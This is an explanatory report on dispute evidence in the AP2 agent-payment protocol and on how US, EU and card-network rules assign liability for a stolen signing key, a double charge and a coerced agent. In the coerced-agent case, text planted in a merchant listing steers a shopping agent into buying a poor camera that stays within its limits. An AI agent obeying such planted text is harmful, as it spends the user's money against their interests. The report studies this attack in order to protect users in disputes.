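After a purchase, AP2 relies on four signed records.

| Record | Who signs it | What it shows in the camera purchase | What links it to the others |
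|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | User, or agent under an open mandate | Approval of this cart | `checkout_hash` |
| Payment Mandate | User, or agent under an open mandate | Approval to pay this shop $45 with this card | `transaction_id`, which holds the same hash |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | The shop accepted the order, with an order number | Hash of the closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | The payment succeeded, with a payment number | Hash of the closed Payment Mandate |

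Whoever examines the dispute has to do five things:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate under the rules the merchant should have followed.
2. Compute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout again, without relying on the stored value.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt refers to this Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate against the same checkout hash.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt refers to this Payment Mandate.

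If every check passes, the four records belong together and nobody has altered them. They prove which cart, price, merchant and card somebody approved with a particular key, and that the merchant and processor accepted the approval. It takes other evidence to prove that the camera arrived or that the user was the person using the key. If the agent's provider signed on the user's behalf, the signature is only the provider's claim that the user consented.

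No single firm necessarily has all four records. The merchant holds the checkout pair and the payment firms hold the payment pair, while the shopping agent may hold both. A bank with only the payment pair can see that $45 went to a camera shop, but not what was in the cart. According to AP2's guidance for implementers, firms must also store each mandate's exact encoded text and the disclosed fields, because a reformatted copy would produce a different hash.

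AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep the records, how to retrieve them or how to resolve disputes. An adjudicator such as a card network is meant to compare the mandates with the customer's complaint.

### Three disputed cameras

Suppose a thief copies the user's key, signs a mandate with a $5,000 limit and has a $2,000 camera sent to another address. The signatures and hashes are all valid, so the user has to rely on other evidence, such as an unfamiliar device or delivery address. The thief can backdate the mandate to before the user reported the theft, so its date may not help. Receipt dates are more reliable, unless the merchant is involved in the fraud.

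Replay is easier to prove. If a merchant charges $45 twice on one Payment Mandate, two Payment Receipts with different payment numbers should refer to the same mandate. A dishonest merchant that processes its own payments might not issue the second receipt, but the bank statement would still show both charges. Buying three cameras under one open mandate is harder to spot because it produces three complete sets of records, and each looks correct until somebody notices that all three depend on the same mandate.

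In the third dispute, planted text led the agent to buy the worst approved camera for $49. An agent that had not seen the planted text might have bought the same camera because the better ones had sold out. The two purchases would produce identical records except for dates and random values, so nobody could use those records to distinguish them. The user needs evidence of why the agent chose that camera.

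| | Stolen user key | One mandate charged twice | Coerced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hashes | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Signed limits | Met, because the thief wrote them | Met by each charge | Met |
| Sign of trouble in the records | None | Two payments for one mandate | None |
| Most useful other evidence | Device, delivery address, report of the theft | Bank statement | What the agent read |

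### Evidence that nobody keeps

AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep the listings, messages and tool results that the agent read. A merchant could therefore remove planted text the day after the sale. In version 0.1, AP2's Intent Mandate could include a "Prompt Playback", the agent's understanding of the request in plain language, but version 0.2 defines no such field. An adjudicator could have compared the playback with the purchase, although a manipulated agent might have written it.

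Aviv and colleagues describe three related gaps. AP2 has no audit trail of each company's decisions or of how the user gave consent (T-40). Without data on an agent's normal behaviour, a hijacked agent can look like an ordinary one (T-41). AP2 also provides no way to prove that a missing record ever existed (T-39). This last gap matters most for the checkout pair, because only the merchant and the shopping agent are expected to supply that pair. In a coercion dispute, the merchant may have planted the text and the shopping agent may have failed to catch it. Users would be better protected if they automatically received their own copies.

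A marketplace can also hide the seller (T-43). It signs the checkout in its own name, while another business sets the price, writes the listing and ships the camera. The user then has proof against the marketplace but may not be able to identify the seller responsible. AP2 doesn't prescribe what the checkout contains, so a marketplace could add the seller's identity without waiting for a new version of the protocol.

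Companies can also destroy evidence when they delete personal data as the law requires (T-44). The EU's data protection law makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but a company may delete a record before it learns of the claim. Visa requires an order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days, but EU law gives payers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A platform that kept confirmations only for Visa's minimum could delete one about nine months before that deadline.

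The remaining two gaps affect old signatures. When a company replaces its signing key, it may stop publishing the old public key or lose the proof that verifiers trusted that key on the day of purchase (T-36). If companies replace keys every 90 days, as Huang and Huang recommend, many disputes will involve retired keys. Companies should store the public key, its certificate and its status on the day of purchase with each mandate.

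Companies may also keep mandates for longer than P-256 signatures remain secure (T-38). Once attackers can forge these signatures, they can create backdated mandates, and genuine ones lose much of their value as evidence. A company can prevent this by adding an independent timestamp, signed with a newer scheme, before forgery becomes possible. The problem mainly affects lawsuits and audits years later, since most card disputes end much sooner.

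### US debit payments under Regulation E

No law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants. Banks and courts have to apply rules written for people.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. A transfer made with the stolen key appears to fit this definition. *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, published by the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), contains the closest official statement, which is that person-to-person transfers made with stolen login details are unauthorised. The consumer bears at most $50 of the loss if they report the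 theft within two business days, and usually at most $500 after that. If they miss the 60-day deadline that follows a bank statement, there is no cap on their losses from transfers made after the deadline. A duplicate charge is an error that the consumer can ask the bank to correct.

Liability for a coerced purchase is much less certain. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a consumer who gives a card to someone such as a co-worker is fully liable for any overspending until they tell the bank that this person may no longer use the card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm alert, similarly concludes that an AI agent's payments are presumptively authorised once a consumer has given the agent their credentials, even if the agent does something the consumer didn't intend.

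Others consider the question open. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) finds that Regulation E has no clear framework for an agent that breaks its instructions. CBA, the trade association for US retail banks, also says it is uncertain how existing rules apply. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that agent purchases could dramatically increase their liability, which would be less of a concern if Goodwin's reading were secure.

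A user whose agent was coerced could argue that the attacker, not the agent, started the payment. The CFPB also treats transfers as unauthorised when a criminal obtained the login details by fraud. But an attacker who plants text in a listing never obtains the user's credentials, and a user who receives the camera has received some benefit. The user's argument is stronger if the agent had the camera sent to the attacker. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026, so the question is unsettled.

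### US credit cards under Regulation Z

Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, which protects a cardholder whose key is stolen. The cardholder can also dispute a duplicate charge as a billing error. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) applies these protections, and those in Regulation E, to purchases by agents.

Use of a card counts as authorised if the person using it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe someone may act for the cardholder. A mandate that names the agent's key seems close to a textbook example. Goodwin considers the test broad enough to arguably cover an agent that exceeds its actual authority, though regulators have not yet applied it to AI.

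Cardholders can separately dispute goods they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. This would help if the shop sent a different camera, but not if it sent the poor camera listed in the signed checkout. Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise some complaints about a merchant with the card issuer, but generally only for purchases above $50, which excludes the $49 camera.

### EU payment law

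The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs these payments until a new regulation replaces it. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their payment provider. If the payer denies consent, the provider has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and the recorded use of a card or key isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation. A valid mandate therefore doesn't automatically defeat a claim that somebody stole the key.

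The provider normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the provider didn't require strong customer authentication, the payer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

That exception raises a difficult question about open mandates. For online payments, strong authentication normally has to be tied to a specific amount and payee, which AP2's glossary calls dynamic linking. A user who approves "up to $50 at any of three shops" with a fingerprint has not seen the final amount or payee. It is unsettled whether that approval is enough for the later payment.

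The status of a coerced purchase depends on whether it fell within the user's consent. The $49 camera met every limit, so the user would probably have a weak claim under payment law. PSD2 also allows refunds of some payments collected by merchants if the payer didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. That might help the user who asked for a $50 camera and paid $80, although that user approved the higher limit. EU consumer law offers a simpler remedy because buyers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

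On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for agents that conclude contracts. As Chargeflow summarises it, consumers could require confirmation of every purchase, some purchases or none, and would keep their consumer rights whichever they chose. An agent provider that was paid to propose a contract would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation. The proposal isn't law, and it leaves the validity of contracts to national courts.

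### Card-network rules

Under card network procedures, a bank can reverse a disputed payment through a chargeback, and the merchant can contest the reversal with evidence. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action by an agent payment provider "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the agent software company TinyFish.

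The same rules require an agent to use only criteria set by the cardholder, so an agent that overspends may put its provider in breach. The cardholder is still responsible under Visa's rules, and Visa has added no separate dispute procedure. But network rules can't override protections in US or EU law, so Visa's rules don't make a cardholder liable for a thief's purchases beyond the legal caps.

TinyFish found no reason code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no field for the contents of a mandate. The evidence already used in disputes favours the merchant in a coercion case. TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec* lists proof of the cardholder's identity, delivery to a verified address and a device that matches an earlier undisputed purchase. All three could be genuine even when a manipulated agent buys its user a bad camera. TinyFish's *The Chargeback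 Form Has No Box for This* repeats a similar example from Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight that is within every limit but has a connection too short to make.

Mastercard's published principles for agent payments call for clear intent, secure credentials and verifiable agents, but don't assign liability. Worldpay's *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* describes the division of losses among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved, except in straightforward fraud.

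| Rules | Stolen key | One mandate charged twice | Coerced agent, purchase within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Mostly the bank | Bank corrects the error | Probably the consumer, but unsettled |
| Regulation Z | Card issuer, above $50 | Card issuer corrects the error | Probably the consumer, but unsettled |
| PSD2 | Mostly the payment provider | Payment provider refunds the extra charge | Probably the consumer, but unsettled |
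| Visa's rules | Existing fraud disputes | Existing duplicate-charge disputes | Cardholder, subject to existing disputes and the law |

These are the initial results between the consumer and the bank. The bank may then recover the money from the merchant.

### Whether a mandate should bind the user

One argument for treating a signed mandate as the user's authorisation is that it protects honest merchants, who can check the signatures and ship what was ordered but cannot see inside the agent. If users could reject any disappointing purchase by alleging manipulation, merchants would pay for losses they couldn't prevent, and false claims would be indistinguishable from true ones. Another argument is that the user chose the agent and could have set tighter limits. PayPal promotes mandates on similar grounds, as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants.

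The argument against treating a mandate as conclusive is that it proves much less than authorisation. People often approve terms they haven't read carefully, and in some systems they don't hold the signing key. They also can't inspect or retrain the agent, but its provider can. Making mandates conclusive would protect a merchant that planted hostile text to manipulate the agent, because the merchant's records would be in order. US law puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank, and PSD2 requires more than a record that somebody used the card or key. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in September 2026 against using agents to shield companies from blame, although his remarks created no new rule.

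The arguments favour treating a mandate as strong but rebuttable evidence. An honest merchant should be able to rely on it for a purchase within its limits, but a merchant that manipulated the agent should not. If the merchant was honest and an outsider manipulated the agent, the agent's provider is better placed than the user to prevent the loss. Users can rebut a mandate only if they can find out what the agent read, so the provider should have to keep a record of this and produce it in a dispute.
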